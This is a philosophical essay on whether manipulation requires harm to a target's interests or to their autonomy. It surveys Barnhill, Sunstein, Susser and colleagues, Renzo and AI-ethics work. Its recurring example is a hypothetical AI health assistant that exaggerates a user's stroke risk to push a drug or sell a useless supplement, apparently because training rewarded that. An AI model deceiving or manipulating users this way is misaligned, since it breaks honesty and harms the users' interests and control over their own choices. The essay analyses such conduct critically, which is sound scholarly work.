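# Harm to interests and harm to autonomy as conditions for manipulation

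## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Manipulation, in ordinary speech and in most philosophical writing, is influence that works neither by honest argument nor by force. Guilt trips, scare stories and pressure from friends are familiar examples. The word is usually a criticism, which suggests that the target (the person being influenced) has been harmed in some way. People disagree about what that harm is and whether manipulation requires it. Some hold that influence is manipulation only if it leaves the target worse off, others only if it undermines the target's control over their own choices. A third group thinks neither is required, because what matters is the way the influencer (the person or system exerting the influence) tries to influence the target.

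The disagreement has become practical now that AI systems advise very large numbers of people on health, money and politics. A developer or regulator who wants to stop such a system from manipulating its users has to know whether to look for bad results, bad methods or both.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

Suppose a mother wants her grown son to come home for the holidays. She can truthfully tell him that his grandmother will be there and that train fares go up on Friday. This is rational persuasion, because it gives him relevant facts to weigh for himself. She can threaten to stop paying his rent unless he comes, which is coercion. She can tell him that his father is ill when he isn't, which is deception. Or she can sigh that she is used to people forgetting her, and keep at it until he feels guilty enough to book a ticket. This leaves all his options open, and she need not say anything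 false, but most people would call it manipulation.

Coercion changes a person's options. Manipulation, according to the philosopher Joseph Raz, leaves the options as they were and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). The son who may lose his rent money sees clearly that his situation has got worse. The guilty son has the same options as before but now judges them differently. In a case between these two, a doctor might make it plain that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient might give in for the sake of the relationship. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in one of the earliest philosophical accounts, counted that kind of pressure as manipulation.

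The relation between deception and manipulation is less settled. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) treats deception as the special case of manipulation in which the influencer instils a false belief. The political theorist Robert Goodin went further and made deception part of all manipulation, but the guilt trip is hard to fit into Goodin's account because it can work without any falsehood. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), experts often define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. The guilt trip is hard to fit into this definition too, since the son may understand exactly what his mother is doing and book the ticket anyway. Bengio and colleagues add that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation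 from legitimate influence.

Much of that disagreement concerns the border between manipulation and rational persuasion. An appeal to emotion is not necessarily manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does are not obviously manipulative, even when they teach the smoker nothing new. Accuracy does not rule out manipulation either. Some evidence suggests that patients more readily accept an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die, and a surgeon can choose the wording with that in mind. Many real conversations contain both rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body.

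### Identifying manipulation and judging it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation separates two questions. The identification question is which influences are manipulation, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. They are easy to confuse because people who call something manipulation are usually also condemning it.

Harm can bear on either question. Someone who says "that wasn't manipulation, it did her good" is using harm to identify manipulation. Another who says "it was manipulation, but it did no harm" has already identified it on other grounds and is using harm to judge it. The two might agree that the act was acceptable but disagree about whether it was manipulation.

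The views discussed here answer the identification question, and two of them do so by stating a necessary condition, a requirement that every instance must meet, though meeting it may not be enough. Under the interest condition, influence is manipulation only if it damages the target's interests or is likely to. Anne Barnhill's definition contains a requirement of this kind, since she defines manipulation as influence that makes someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways typically or likely against their self-interest. Under the autonomy condition, influence is manipulation only if it undermines the target's autonomy.

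Few people accept harm to interests as the whole answer to the evaluation question. If manipulation were wrong only when and because it harmed the target, then benevolent manipulation, meaning manipulation intended to benefit the target, could never be wrong in any respect if it succeeded. Most people find that implausible. They still argue about whether it is acceptable to steer patients or shoppers by subtle means, even when the steering demonstrably helps. This does not refute the interest condition, because a person who accepts it can deny that a helpful scare story is manipulation and still object to it as a lie.

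Harm to autonomy can also be either part of the definition of manipulation or a reason manipulation is bad. Bengio and colleagues report that many ethicists regard manipulation as intrinsically harmful because people under its influence are not in control of their own behaviour. This is a claim about why manipulation is bad, and one can accept it without making loss of control part of the definition.

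The usual view is that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning that it is wrong in one respect, though other considerations may justify the act overall. The encyclopedia's example is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Few people would say that the interrogator should have refrained. But if manipulation is pro tanto wrong, something still counts against it, and the interrogator would do better to get the location by other means if any were available. A weaker position is that manipulation is only prima facie wrong, which means that there is a presumption against it that can lapse altogether. For example, a footballer who feints to get past a defender does nothing wrong, and has no reason to look for a less deceptive way past.

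### Interests

A person's interests are whatever makes their life go better or worse for them. Philosophers also call this welfare or well-being. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes harm, broadly, as a setback to legitimate interests. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites a comparative definition, under which an action harms a person overall if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it.

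The meaning of "better off" depends on one's theory of welfare, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes the three standard theories. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's thought experiment of a machine that would give a person any experiences they liked for the rest of their life, without their knowing they were in it. Many people say they would not plug in, because they want to actually write a novel, for example, and not just have the experience of writing one.

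Desire theorists can explain that refusal, since they hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants, and a person on the machine never actually writes the novel. Derek Parfit raises a problem for their view with the case of a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning, with free supplies guaranteed. A person who starts taking it will satisfy thousands of extra desires but seems to gain nothing. Some desire theorists reply by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or by counting only the desires a person would have if fully informed.

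According to objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people apart from the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. Critics find this elitist because it implies that something can be good for people who neither enjoy it nor want it.

On all three theories, a person who spends money on a worthless remedy and stays ill is worse off. The choice between the theories matters more when an influence changes what the person enjoys or wants. It also matters for the distinction between interests and autonomy, because an objective list may include autonomy itself. If it does, every loss of autonomy is also a loss of welfare in one respect, and an influence that improves someone's health by deceiving them both helps and harms their interests. The interest condition then remains distinct from the autonomy condition only if one excludes autonomy when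 assessing interests, or asks whether the person is worse off on balance.

### Autonomy

Autonomy is a person's capacity to govern their own beliefs, aims and choices by reasons they can examine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from freedom, which concerns the ability to act, whereas autonomy concerns whether the desires and values behind the act are the person's own. A person can also be autonomous in general but not in one matter. For example, an addicted smoker may still govern the rest of their life.

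Theories of autonomy usually require both competence and authenticity. Competence covers rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity is harder to define. On Harry Frankfurt's influential account, a person acts autonomously when they identify with the desire that moves them, meaning they want it to be the one they act on. A smoker who lights up while wishing that the craving did not move them to smoke fails this test.

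Critics object that a skilled manipulator could shape the reflective wish as easily as the craving, and that checking the wish against a still higher wish starts a regress. Some philosophers therefore add a requirement about how the person came to have their desires. Others drop the endorsement requirement and treat autonomy as a set of competences, above all the ability to think critically and respond to reasons.

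Defining manipulation in terms of autonomy risks circularity. Philosophers commonly list independence from manipulation by others as one component of autonomy. If manipulation then means influence that undermines autonomy, each definition depends on the other. Defenders of the autonomy condition therefore need an account of autonomy that does not mention manipulation. Control by reasons one can examine is a reasonable candidate.

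### Process harm and outcome harm

Researchers who study AI often use a different pair of terms. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which comes from the way a person is influenced, from outcome harm, which comes from what the person then believes or does. In their scheme, manipulation always involves process harm, because it damages autonomy or the integrity of the person's thinking, and may or may not lead to outcome harm. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. For example, an AI system might give someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) built their experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* around the same distinction.

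Process harm overlaps heavily with harm to autonomy, and outcome harm with harm to interests, but the two distinctions are different. Process and outcome describe where a harm comes from, while interests and autonomy describe what it damages. A scare story can harm a person's interests during the process, because fear is unpleasant. Months of relying on an assistant for every decision could weaken a person's autonomy as an outcome. Outcome harm can also fall on someone other than the target, as when an AI system manipulates a user into attacking a third person, but the interest condition concerns only the target.

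### One health assistant in four versions

Suppose a man with high blood pressure asks an AI health assistant what to do. Without treatment, he has a 10% chance of a stroke over the next ten years. A well-tested drug would cut that to 7%, with mild side effects. Without advice, he would do nothing. In each version of this case, he follows the assistant's advice.

- (a) The assistant gives him the true figures in terms he can follow. He takes the drug and benefits from it.
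- (b) The assistant tells him that his risk is 40% and dwells on what a stroke would do to his family. Frightened, he takes the same drug and gets the same protection.
- (c) The assistant tells him the same frightening story, but to sell him a supplement that does nothing. He pays for it every month, and his blood pressure stays where it was.
- (d) The assistant gives him the true figures and checks his medical history with care. He takes the drug and has a severe reaction that nobody could have foreseen.

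| | No harm to autonomy | Harm to autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **No harm to interests** | (a) accurate evidence, useful drug | (b) exaggerated danger, useful drug |
| **Harm to interests** | (d) honest advice that turns out badly | (c) exaggerated danger, useless supplement |

Here, "exaggerates" describes the assistant's output and need not mean that the assistant wants anything. Its developer may have rewarded it in training for each user who started treatment, and inflated figures may have earned more reward. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires an intention. Some would drop the requirement, some would say that such software manipulates only in a looser sense, and others would attribute the manipulation to a careless designer.

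Placing (b) also requires a judgement about interests. The man was frightened, and he now holds a false belief, which is a loss if knowledge belongs on the objective list. He comes out ahead compared with doing nothing, but only because protection from a stroke outweighs the fright and the false belief. He is slightly worse off than in (a), where honest figures led him to the same drug.

Defenders of all three views can agree about (a), (c) and (d). Version (a) is rational persuasion. Version (c) is manipulation, since the assistant misleads the man about his own risk and leaves him poorer and untreated. Version (d) does serious harm but is not manipulation, just as an honest doctor does not manipulate a patient whose treatment happens to go badly. This is why the interest condition makes harm necessary for manipulation but not sufficient.

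Case (b) is manipulation under one condition but not the other. Anyone who holds the interest condition in its plain form has to say that (b) is not manipulation, because the man is better off. They can still object to it as a lie, or as paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices, without their agreement, for their own good. Stokke's *Paternalistic Lying and Deception* describes a similar case between humans, in which a doctor lies to a patient about her condition because the full truth would probably make her severely depressed. Defenders of the autonomy condition count (b) as manipulation. The man did weigh his options, but he used a false number and his fear was out of proportion to the danger, so he was not weighing the reasons he actually had. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* allows for such cases, noting that a person may benefit materially but be worse off in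 terms of autonomy.

People who think manipulation requires neither harm will usually still call (b) manipulation, but for other reasons. Michael Klenk, for example, argues that influence is manipulative when the influencer disregards whether the method reveals reasons to the target. On his account, (b) is manipulation since the assistant came to use the 40% figure because it got users to take the drug, regardless of whether it was true.

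A change to (a) shows how this position differs from the autonomy condition. Suppose the assistant gives the man the true figures only because they got the most users onto the drug, and it would have given him false ones if those had worked better. He reasons well from good evidence, and he benefits. Under the autonomy condition he has not been manipulated, but on an account like Klenk's he may have been.

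## The view that manipulation must damage the target's interests

People who say that someone manipulated them are usually complaining, and the simplest complaint is that the manipulation left them worse off. A salesman frightens a widow into a bad investment, for example, or a husband persuades his wife that she is losing her memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls harm perhaps the most obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong, and gives abusive relationships and exploitative contracts as examples. People who accept the interest condition think that harm is part of what "manipulation" means. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a philosophy paper about well-meaning manipulators, notes that the phrase "benign manipulation" sounds odd, which fits their view.

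The condition also gives a reason not to count harmless influence as manipulation. Candidates dress up for job interviews, although their clothes that day are little evidence of what they are usually like. They are trying to make an impression without giving a reason, but it would be strange to say that they manipulate the interviewer. The interest condition explains why, since the interviewer loses little or nothing, especially if every candidate does the same.

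Definitions for AI systems need some limit of this kind too. Carroll and colleagues treat harm as one of four axes on which these definitions differ. The other three are whether training rewards the system for influencing people, whether the system can be understood as planning to do so, and whether people are unaware of the influence. Because judgements of harm are contestable, some researchers would count all intentional influence as manipulative, harmful or not. Carroll and colleagues object that a system that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises has to change what the student believes in order to be useful.

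A third argument concerns enforcement. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that manipulation occurs in advertising, political campaigns, friendships and families, that it often does little or no harm, and that the burdens of regulating all of it would generally far exceed the benefits. In a later chapter, *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025), Sunstein proposes that the law begin with the most egregious practices, since some manipulators are in effect thieves. A regulator with a small staff would then pursue the assistant that sells useless supplements in version (c) before the one that exaggerates the case for a useful drug in version (b).

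This is a good argument about which manipulation to punish, but it doesn't show that the rest isn't manipulation. Sunstein defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation, and harm is not part of this definition. A legislature could adopt such a definition and still ban only the harmful cases, as statutes with a harm threshold do.

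Sunstein explains why manipulation and harm so often go together. Following John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, he assumes that people usually know their own interests better than outsiders do. An influencer whose proposal really served the target could normally just explain it, so one who manipulates instead may well be hiding that the proposal serves somebody else. This makes manipulation a warning sign of harm, but it doesn't show that manipulation always harms the target.

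### Barnhill's self-interest clause

Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition is the best-known definition of manipulation with a clause about the target's interests. She defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for them, in ways that are either "typically not in her self-interest" or likely not to be in the particular context. The idea of falling short of ideals comes from the philosopher Robert Noggle. For example, a belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it does not suit the situation. In an earlier draft, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill arrived at the self-interest clause by testing successive wordings against invented cases.

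Most harmless influence can be excluded without requiring that manipulation damage the target's interests. Suppose a homeowner bakes cookies before an open house so that buyers will like the smell, and a bakery puts fresh cookies in its open window for the same reason. Barnhill counts only the first as manipulation, whether or not the house buyers end up worse off. A pleasant smell is a poor reason to buy a house but a good reason to buy a cookie, so only the house buyers fall short of an ideal.

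Barnhill added the clause to deal with a different problem. In one invented case, Karl Rove tells George W. Bush that approving torture and invading Iraq will look tough and get him re-elected, and Bush, who wants to be re-elected, agrees. Bush falls short of several ideals because he is too self-interested and feels too little guilt or compassion. But Barnhill thinks Rove has only given him information and advice. When Dick Cheney gets the same result by flattering Bush's image of himself as a cowboy, Barnhill calls it manipulation.

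Barnhill argues that manipulation doesn't have to make people act against their best interests, so we can't explain the Rove case just by saying that his advice doesn't. In Barnhill's example, a nurse gets a stubborn heart patient to take his medicine by asking, flirtatiously, whether he is going to make her beg. The medicine greatly reduces his chance of another heart attack, but Barnhill still counts what the nurse does as manipulation.

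The later wordings therefore concern how the target falls short, and no longer whether this particular act did any damage. In the next case, Rove reminds Bush, a Yale graduate, that his likely opponent went to Princeton, to stir up his competitive malice. If the malice is cold and under control, Barnhill sees no manipulation, because acting on such a motive is likely to serve Bush's interests. If it is hot and Bush can't fully control it, Barnhill does see manipulation, because people who lose control of themselves typically suffer for it. The word "typically" comes from this case, and the part about context comes from a last variation, in which Rove secretly works for the opponent and knows that voters will notice the malice during a debate and turn against Bush. Even cold malice will then probably hurt Bush, so Barnhill counts the reminder as manipulation.

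Sunstein objects that Barnhill's definition leaves out manipulation that benefits the target. For example, someone might be manipulated into buying a car and end up enjoying it very much. This is a serious objection to any definition that requires actual harm, but it has much less force against Barnhill's, because a buyer who ends up with a good car may still have chosen it in a way that typically costs people money. Barnhill deliberately included a case of the same sort, the heart patient.

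Robert Goodin's older test refers to the target's will where Barnhill refers to interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodin requires both deception and interference contrary to the target's "putative will", which is roughly what one would presume the target wants. On a desire theory of welfare, acting against someone's will is much the same as acting against their interests. On other theories the two can differ. Someone who tricks a contented smoker into quitting, for example, acts against the smoker's will but probably in the smoker's interests. Goodin's test gives no clear answer for version (b), because the man presumably wants to avoid a stroke but presumably also wants not to decide on the basis of a false number.

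### Five versions of the condition

"Damage" could mean harm the target suffered or was likely to suffer, harm the tactic usually does to people, harm the influencer intended, or a gain the influencer made at the target's expense. In version (b), the assistant exaggerates a man's risk of a stroke and he takes a useful drug. Whether this counts as damage depends on which meaning is used.

**Actual harm.** It is hard to say whether the man gained. He is better off if a lower risk of stroke counts as a benefit in itself. But suppose that only what eventually happens to him counts. Of 100 men in his position, about ten would have a stroke within ten years without the drug, and about seven would with it. If the drug never causes a stroke, it prevents three. The other 97 men, 90 who would not have had a stroke anyway and seven who have one despite the drug, get a fright, a false belief and some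 mild side effects without any benefit. If manipulation requires actual harm, the assistant manipulated those 97 but not the other three, although it told all 100 the same thing and nobody could ever find out which three the drug helped.

**Expected harm.** On this reading, we weigh each possible outcome by how probable it was when the assistant gave its advice. The cut in risk outweighs the fright and the side effects, so (b) is not manipulation. But the answer can change with the listener. If the drug reduces everyone's risk in the same proportion, a man who starts at 1% ends at 0.7%, and the side effects may well outweigh that small gain. Telling him the same scare story would then be manipulation, though telling it to the first man would not. That isn't absurd, since a pill can also help one person and harm another. But a developer checking the assistant for manipulation would need to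 know a lot about each user's health.

**Harm typical of the tactic** is closest to the first half of Barnhill's clause, and whether (b) is manipulation depends on how one describes what the man did. People who act on an exaggerated danger typically waste money and worry, which would make it manipulation. People who act on a strong fear of a real disease, when a good drug for it exists, typically do well. Barnhill's verdict on the nurse suggests the broader description, because patients who take an effective heart drug to please a nurse also do well. However, Barnhill's draft excludes simple lies from manipulation, so the false figure would not be enough by itself, and the case would rest on the fear that the assistant stirred up by dwelling on the man's family.

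**Intended harm.** If the developer wanted users to get treatment, nobody intended any harm and (b) is not manipulation. But this condition may wrongly exclude (c) too. Few manipulators want to harm their targets for its own sake, and the supplement company wants the man's money and would be just as happy if the supplement worked.

One could require only that influencers believe they are making the target worse off, but then a self-serving belief could keep someone from counting as a manipulator. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, makes a similar objection to Noggle's view that manipulators move people away from what the manipulators consider ideal for those people. Werner imagines a man called Egon who sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal state whenever they serve his purposes. On Noggle's account, Egon could lie and play on people's emotions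 without manipulating anyone. If he also believed that serving him was good for them, he would not count as a manipulator under this version of the interest condition either.

**Benefit at the target's expense.** Some definitions of human manipulation require that the manipulator benefit. Carroll and colleagues connect this with an AI system's incentives, meaning the behaviour that increases its reward in training. The assistant in (b) may have earned such a reward, and its developer may have earned a fee, but neither gained at the man's expense, whereas the company in (c) did. Requiring a gain at the target's expense excludes manipulators who do damage for other reasons. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* describes how the heroine of the film *Amélie* secretly swaps a greengrocer's slippers for a smaller pair, changes his speed dial and tampers with his lamp until he is nearly out of his mind.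 The employee he bullies benefits, and she gets nothing, but it would be odd to say for that reason that she wasn't manipulating him.

| Harm required | (b) exaggerated danger, useful drug | (c) exaggerated danger, useless supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | No, if lower risk is itself a gain; otherwise yes for about 97 men in 100 | Yes |
| Expected | No | Yes |
| Typical of the tactic | Depends on how one describes the tactic | Yes |
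| Intended | No | No, if the company only wants money |
| Benefit at the target's expense | No | Yes |

### Luck

If the condition requires actual harm, whether someone was manipulated can depend on luck, as the 97 men and the other three already show. A change to (c) makes the problem plainer. Suppose a factory mix-up puts a real blood-pressure drug into some of the supplement bottles, and the men who happen to buy them get better. The assistant told these men exactly what it told everyone else, and they believed it for the same reasons, but under this version of the condition it manipulated only the men with ordinary bottles.

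Defenders can answer that whether a word applies often depends on luck. A gunman who misses, for example, has not killed anybody. Barnhill treats manipulation as a success term too, so someone who tries to manipulate a person and fails has only attempted it. This answer helps a little, but the luck in a failed attempt concerns whether the influence works on the target, and in the mix-up it worked on every buyer. The buyers differ in what happened later in their bodies, which seems to have nothing to do with how the assistant got them to buy.

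The better answer is to require expected or typical harm. All the buyers then meet the condition, because the supplement was a bad bet for each of them when they paid. This answers the objection, but it gives up some of the condition's appeal. A lucky buyer came out well, so he can't complain that he lost by the deal. He has to complain about the risk, or about the sort of thing the assistant did to him. Similarly, an influencer can no longer show that there was no manipulation by saying "it did her good". He has to argue that it was likely to do her good, or that such methods usually do.

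This also makes the condition more useful in practice. The effects of medical advice can take ten years to appear, and a developer deciding whether to release an assistant can't wait for them.

### Influence that benefits the target

Manipulation that helps its target still seems pro tanto wrong, so philosophers rarely hold that manipulation is wrong only because it harms the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports few, if any, defences of that view, but says that any harm does make the manipulation worse.

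Even writers who care a great deal about welfare tend not to claim that manipulation must damage the target's interests. In *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein gives two separate reasons why manipulation is wrong. He says that it insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency, and that it replaces their choices with those of outsiders who probably know less about their lives. In *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron calls for a clearer distinction between good and bad manipulation. He says manipulation is bad because it aims to prevent reflection that would serve the decision maker's goals, or the choice such reflection would produce. Using welfare to distinguish good manipulation from bad, as Baron does, would be pointless if all manipulation were harmful by definition.

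People who hold the interest condition can deny that a helpful scare story is manipulation, but they must then also deny that the nurse manipulated the heart patient, which is harder. Most people would call what the nurse did manipulation, even if mild, and learning how well the drug works would not change their minds.

Sunstein's 2015 paper offers a possible explanation of that reaction. Sunstein suggests that, on welfarist grounds, the norm against manipulation is a rule of thumb. It works well because manipulators are often ignorant or selfish, but it can go badly wrong when a manipulator is well informed and cares about the target. Discomfort about the nurse might then be a sound habit applied to a case where it isn't needed. This is plausible as psychology, but it could explain a correct reaction as easily as a mistaken one. It also concerns whether the nurse did anything wrong, not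 whether the nurse was manipulative. Sunstein himself counts some helpful acts as manipulation. On Sunstein's account, officials who warn that a risk will triple, when it will rise from 1 to 3 in 100,000, are being mildly manipulative, but may be justified if the warning saves enough lives.

A bolder reply is that the target does not really benefit. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* defends what it calls the veto power view of welfare, on which good things such as love, knowledge and pleasure are good for a person only if that person is willing to have them, and to have them come about in the way they do. Someone who is looking for love may still not want friends to arrange it by seating them beside a suitable stranger at a dinner party. On this view, if the friends do it anyway, they have not helped, even if the evening goes well. Surprise parties can still be good for a person, because one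 can often presume that the person would welcome the surprise.

The paper supports this with an argument about who is entitled to complain. In its example, Frank gives Jane earrings that he stole. Jane likes them, and the person Frank has wronged is their owner. If manipulation could benefit its targets and still be wrong because it broke some general moral rule, they would be like Jane and have no complaint of their own. But they do seem to have one, so the paper concludes that it is better to deny that they benefited.

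This argument assumes that people can complain on their own behalf only when somebody has damaged their interests. But a guest who secretly reads his host's diary, for example, has wronged the host even if the host's life goes no worse as a result. The veto power view is also easier to accept for romance than for medicine. The man in (b) would probably refuse to let anyone frighten him into treatment, but if the drug spares him a stroke, it is very hard to believe that he gained nothing. The paper itself makes an exception for emergencies such as severe depression, where overriding what a person now wants may be worthwhile.

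### When interests include autonomy

The veto power view makes what is good for people depend partly on what they are willing to accept. If a theory of welfare does that, the interest condition may no longer be separate from the autonomy condition. The same is true of an objective list theory that includes autonomy, and of a desire theory when the target wants not to be manipulated. Any influence that meets the autonomy condition then also meets the interest condition, so adding the interest condition rules out no further cases.

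Something like this has already happened in work on AI. According to Carroll and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues define manipulation by AI systems using three notions of harm: bypassed rational deliberation, faulty mental states, and the presence of repercussions. The first two are much closer to what defenders of the autonomy condition have in mind than to lost money or ill health. Carroll and colleagues also note that one could call even beneficial manipulation harmful because it overrides autonomy. Anyone who uses "harm" this way will count (b) as harmful, and the two conditions will no longer differ on it.

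By itself, the veto power view implies only that an unwanted good leaves the person no better off, whereas the interest condition requires that they be worse off, or likely to be. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* locates the loss in the consequences of manipulation. Manipulators often divert people from plans that were right for them, and people who find out feel hurt or patronised. These losses are common, but a careful and lucky manipulator could avoid them.

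Defenders of the interest condition can keep it separate from the autonomy condition by leaving autonomy out when they assess interests. Hedonists need no special rule to do this, because they think a loss of autonomy matters only through its effects on pleasure and pain. It is more awkward for desire theorists, who would have to ignore the strong and widespread desire for autonomy while counting all other desires.

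Asking whether the target is worse off on balance also makes the two conditions give different results, but only where the benefit is large, as in (b). If the assistant used the same sort of scare to make the man change his toothpaste, the benefit would be too small to offset his loss of control, and the two conditions would give the same result. The difficulty is deciding how much a loss of control counts against a gain in health. Two doctors who valued autonomy differently could disagree about whether the assistant had manipulated the man, even if they agreed about everything it told him and everything the drug did for him.

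## The view that manipulation must undermine the target's autonomy

Defenders of the autonomy condition ask whether the influence undermined the target's control over the choice. They can answer without knowing how the choice turned out, so they don't have to weigh a loss of control against a gain in health. On this view, the assistant in version (b) manipulated the man by giving him an inflated risk figure, however much good the drug did him.

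Luck is therefore less of a problem for this view. In the factory mix-up, the lucky and unlucky buyers all made their decisions based on the same false story, so the assistant manipulated all of them. The case of the nurse who flirts with a heart patient until he takes his medicine is also easier to classify as manipulation. He takes it to please her rather than to protect his heart, which is a poor way to decide about medicine even when the medicine works.

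Medical consent provides a further argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent. If a surgeon gets a patient's signature by exaggerating what will happen without an operation, a good result doesn't make the consent valid, because the fault lies in how the patient came to agree.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that manipulation damages people's interests by damaging their autonomy. People normally try to protect their own interests, so those who lose control of their decisions tend to end up worse off, for example by overpaying. On this view, a regulator who protects shoppers' money but ignores their loss of control leaves the cause of the harm in place. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think that even helpful manipulation harms people,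 because it leaves them unable to understand their own behaviour, but that saving a life could justify it.

### What manipulation damages

People who hold this view still disagree about what the manipulator damages. Joseph Raz says that manipulation perverts the way a person reaches decisions, forms preferences and adopts goals. His claim reflects an ideal of autonomy on which people should make their own lives. On this view, manipulation damages a person's independence because somebody else has shaped the goals the person lives by, which an influencer can do without removing any options.

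It is hard to say which influences pervert a decision and which merely affect it. If every non-rational influence perverts decisions, the definition counts far too many influences as manipulation. For example, someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks other people to imagine being treated the same way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, this may work more through feelings than facts, but it is hard to believe that all such appeals are manipulative.

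Susser and colleagues give the more definite answer that manipulation damages awareness. They define it as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how the target makes decisions. "Hidden" means that the target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. One of their examples is a psychiatrist's advertisement shown only to people the advertiser suspects are depressed, at the times of day when they probably feel worst. Those people can see the advertisement, but not why they are seeing it at that moment.

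Susser and colleagues think we can usually notice the many influences we are always under and take them into account. We can't do this with a hidden influence, so we may pursue ends we haven't chosen, or act for reasons that aren't really our own. Version (b) counts as manipulation on their account because they treat deception as one way of hiding an influence. The man knows the assistant is recommending a drug, but he doesn't know it inflated the figure.

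In 2015, Jason Hanna defined manipulation, or at least some of it, as the intentional use of non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". This definition can cover the son whose mother makes him feel guilty about the holidays, even if he thinks about the trip for days. Philosophers often say that manipulation bypasses reason, but taken literally, this describes little besides hypnosis and subliminal advertising as popularly imagined. Hanna's definition also explains why graphic anti-smoking pictures need not be manipulative, since they may help a smoker take a real danger seriously.

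Hanna also judges the faults in a target's thinking by an objective standard. This deals with Werner's example of Egon, because Egon's self-serving opinion of what is ideal for other people doesn't affect whether he has made their deliberation worse.

Massimo Renzo's account, published in 2025, is the most developed of the four. Renzo says manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, to make them fall short. People can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. The man in (c) falls short in the first way, since he has no good reason to buy a useless supplement. The man in (b) does have a good reason to take the drug, but he takes it because of a danger that doesn't exist.

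On Renzo's account, the manipulator needs the target's ability to reason. The inflated figure works on the man because he can see that a large risk justifies taking a drug every day, and he would have used the same ability to judge the true figures. Renzo says the manipulator co-opts the target's agency and turns it "against itself". The manipulator uses the target's own reasoning as a step in a plan, whereas a loud noise might simply make someone think badly.

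Anyone who defines manipulation by its effect on how a person responds to reasons must say which reasons count. A shopper who buys an expensive coat on credit may have reason to buy it given what she wants today, but not given what she will want when the bill comes. If outsiders decide which reasons are good, they may see manipulation wherever people choose differently from them. Sarah Skwire made this complaint about the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, whose book *Phishing for Phools* describes many sales practices as manipulative. In Skwire's view, they showed contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves.

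AI systems raise a different difficulty, since Susser and colleagues, Hanna and Renzo all say that the manipulator acts intentionally. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that in many cases where algorithms choose what people see online, no one can identify a manipulative intention or attitude. Graff therefore explains what is troubling about this influence in terms of autonomy rather than manipulation. This approach is consistent with the autonomy condition, which makes damage to autonomy necessary for manipulation but not sufficient, so a developer who has ruled out manipulation may still have a system that damages its users' autonomy.

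### Guilt trips and nagging

The four accounts give different results when the target can see what is going on. The son may know that his mother is trying to make him feel guilty, and a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing. People commonly call both manipulation.

Susser and colleagues reply that someone who openly uses guilt has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. Once the target notices, the attempt becomes one more fact to consider. They would call a person who often does this manipulative, but they say the manipulation succeeds only when the target is unaware of it. Their account fits some guilt trips, since the mother may well hope to seem merely sad. It doesn't fit the teenager, who isn't trying to hide anything and whose nagging works only because the parent notices it. They also assume that people regain control once they see what is happening, but the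 son can know he has done nothing wrong and still be unable to stand the guilt.

Other philosophers require only that the influencer's intention be hidden. Radim Belohrad says that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield says that they use methods that let them deny their intentions. Neither requirement fits the teenager, whose intention is obvious and who has no wish to deny it. According to the paper *Interpersonal Manipulation*, counterexamples have "crippled" accounts based on hidden influence or on the subversion of autonomy. That seems fair for hidden influence, but Hanna and Renzo's account withstands the counterexamples better.

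Both can count an open guilt trip as manipulation if the guilt is out of proportion. The son then gives too much weight to his mother's disappointment, whether or not he knows where his guilt comes from. If he has neglected her for years, the guilt may be deserved and her sighs may remind him of a good reason to visit, so it is much less clear that she is manipulating him.

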